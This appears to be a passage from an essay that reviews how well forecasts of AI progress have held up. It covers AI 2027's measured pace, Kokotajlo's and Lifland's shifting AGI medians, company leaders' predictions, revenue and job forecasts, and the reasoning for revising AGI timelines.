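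*AI 2027* gave its predictions dates and numbers, so its authors can calculate how fast events are moving compared with the scenario. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace for the 2025 predictions at about 65%. By August, with more data, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%.

These percentages depend a lot on the averaging method. In February, grouping the predictions by subject before averaging gave 58–66%, but a simple average of all 15 gave 75%, because seven of them were about computing power, where growth was mostly on schedule. The result for coding time horizons was 104%, or 66% using the curve that the team originally published, which contained an error.

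AI revenue grew faster than in the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd reports that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. SWE-bench scores rose more slowly than in the scenario, reaching 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85%. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects in mid-2026, which Lifland and colleagues count as a miss. They call their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, since the survey they used to measure that attention showed no increase.

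*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's review from October 2025, rated the scenario more favorably than its own authors did. It found that the predictions for August had come true by the end of September or just after. Commenters replied that a month is a long delay for a forecast made only four months ahead. If every four months of the scenario keep taking five months in reality, events that it places 21 months after publication will happen after about 26 months.

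The authors also roughly expected a pace below 100%, because the scenario followed their most likely year and their median forecasts were later. The pace may not stay below 100%. In August, AI's effect on the speed of research was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario, but Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's November estimate puts it five months ahead.

In 2021, before working on *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2025, it could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since.

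*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions and finds three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has the longest record of the three. Of the 69 year-ahead predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 (48%) came true, 13 partly did and 23 didn't. That success rate is hard to judge without knowing how likely each prediction seemed, since it would be excellent for long shots but poor for near certainties.

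### Kokotajlo's moving median

The AI Futures Project has listed its members' past median forecasts for AGI, which it defines roughly as TED-AI. This table adds how long Kokotajlo expected to wait with each forecast. Where he named only a year, the table uses the middle of that year, as the group does.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2027 | 4.5 years |
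| January 2025 | 2027 | 2.5 years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 3.2 years |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4.4 years |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 4.9 years |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 3.2 years |

In January 2026 he expected to wait longer than he had just after ChatGPT came out, despite three years of fast progress. During 2025 he had moved his date later because events were running behind *AI 2027* and because he had come to think that AI with high test scores would need more work than he had assumed before it could replace programmers. Then coding agents improved faster than he expected. In the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update he moved his date earlier, and he did so again in November after METR's report on Anthropic.

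If AGI arrives around 2028, Kokotajlo's 2022 forecast was more accurate than his January 2026 one, and his revisions during 2025 moved his forecast away from the correct date. Those revisions weren't necessarily mistakes, because following the evidence sometimes leads a forecaster away from the right answer.

Eli Lifland's median, by contrast, moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five being towards earlier dates would have been 1 in 32. He seems to have kept reacting too weakly to the evidence. The AI Futures Project quotes his comment from July 2022 that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Since April 2025 his median has moved in both directions.

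### Company leaders

Leaders of AI companies have more often predicted progress too early. In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September that was arguably true at Anthropic, but not in programming generally. In October 2016 Tesla's Elon Musk said that one of the company's cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, a date Tesla missed by years.

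Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 will probably also prove too early. Todd suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, people should expect it in six to 18 months. That correction works well enough for Amodei's prediction about code, but Musk's prediction about his car was off by much more.

### Revenue, jobs and growth

Forecasters have underestimated AI companies' revenue. The 421 people surveyed by AI Digest expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Epoch AI explains that the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But even a threefold rise from the correct figure, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19 billion. Superforecasters later predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, and Todd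 notes that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. His own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may turn out too high.

AI also spread through workplaces a little faster than expected. Most forecasters thought it would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. That would require growth of about 26% a year, which is slower than most other trends in AI.

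Cautious forecasts were right about the wider economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd, who agreed with them, confirms that there hasn't been one. The AI Digest group overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

The GDP forecasts are weak evidence that AGI is far away, though. Revenue of $100 billion a year is about 0.1% of world output, so AI could grow several times faster than anyone predicted and still hardly show up in the statistics. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 could therefore have made the same correct GDP forecast as someone who expects it in 2060.

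### Should AGI dates move earlier?

Underestimating test scores is a reason to expect AGI sooner only if test scores are a good guide to AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher scores than the others but were slightly less accurate, by a margin too small to mean anything. Epoch AI notes that people can agree about future scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree largely because Erdil thinks high scores are weaker evidence of progress towards AGI than Lifland does.

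The misses also aren't independent of each other, so ten of them are closer to one large mistake than to ten separate ones. AI progress sped up in 2024, and anyone who didn't expect the faster pace to last was bound to forecast too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons.

It's harder to say whether the same mistake affects forecasts of open-ended work. Success on FrontierMath carried over to new mathematics, which is more than Todd expected. But a computer or a referee can check a proof, and the problems in RE-Bench are much tidier than real AI research, with quick feedback and little to coordinate. Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Revenue growth is the best evidence against him, since customers pay for usefulness.

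Questions that resolve quickly tend to be those with plenty of data, which has complicated efforts to judge how well AI itself forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on its test. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* replies that the questions settled so far favour short-range topics with a lot of data, and that questions needing more judgement are still open. Similarly, we know which human forecasters were right about AI's test scores in 2025, but almost nothing about who is good at predicting when AI will manage a project for a year.

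The best-known wrong forecasts about machines in the physical world, such as those about driverless cars, gave dates that were too early. Forecasters have not repeatedly underestimated progress there in a similar way. Someone who moves their date for cognitive AGI five years earlier because of FrontierMath therefore has little reason to do the same for embodied AGI, unless they expect cognitive AGI to speed up robotics.

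A hypothetical example shows how much depends on these links. In 2025, a forecaster expected AI to master checkable work in 2035 and open-ended office work in 2040. AI masters checkable work in 2028, after three years rather than ten. If progress on office work is unrelated to progress on checkable work, her date for cognitive AGI stays at 2040, because she already expected office work to come last. If progress on both is faster than she expected by the same factor, the 15-year wait for office work shrinks to four and a half years, and cognitive AGI arrives around the start of 2030. The mathematical results of 2026 are a good reason to move her date some of the way towards 2030, but she can't determine from them how far.

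Another argument for moving forecasts earlier needs no theory about what tests measure. Forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, so anyone who has moved earlier five times in a row, as Lifland had by April 2025, and expects to do so again should move now. The argument no longer applies once someone has made that correction, because moving again for the same misses would count them twice. Todd thinks he had fixed his two main errors by the end of 2025, and Kokotajlo moved his forecast a long way during 2026. LEAP's experts had barely changed theirs by the spring, so they have more reason to move than Todd or Kokotajlo.
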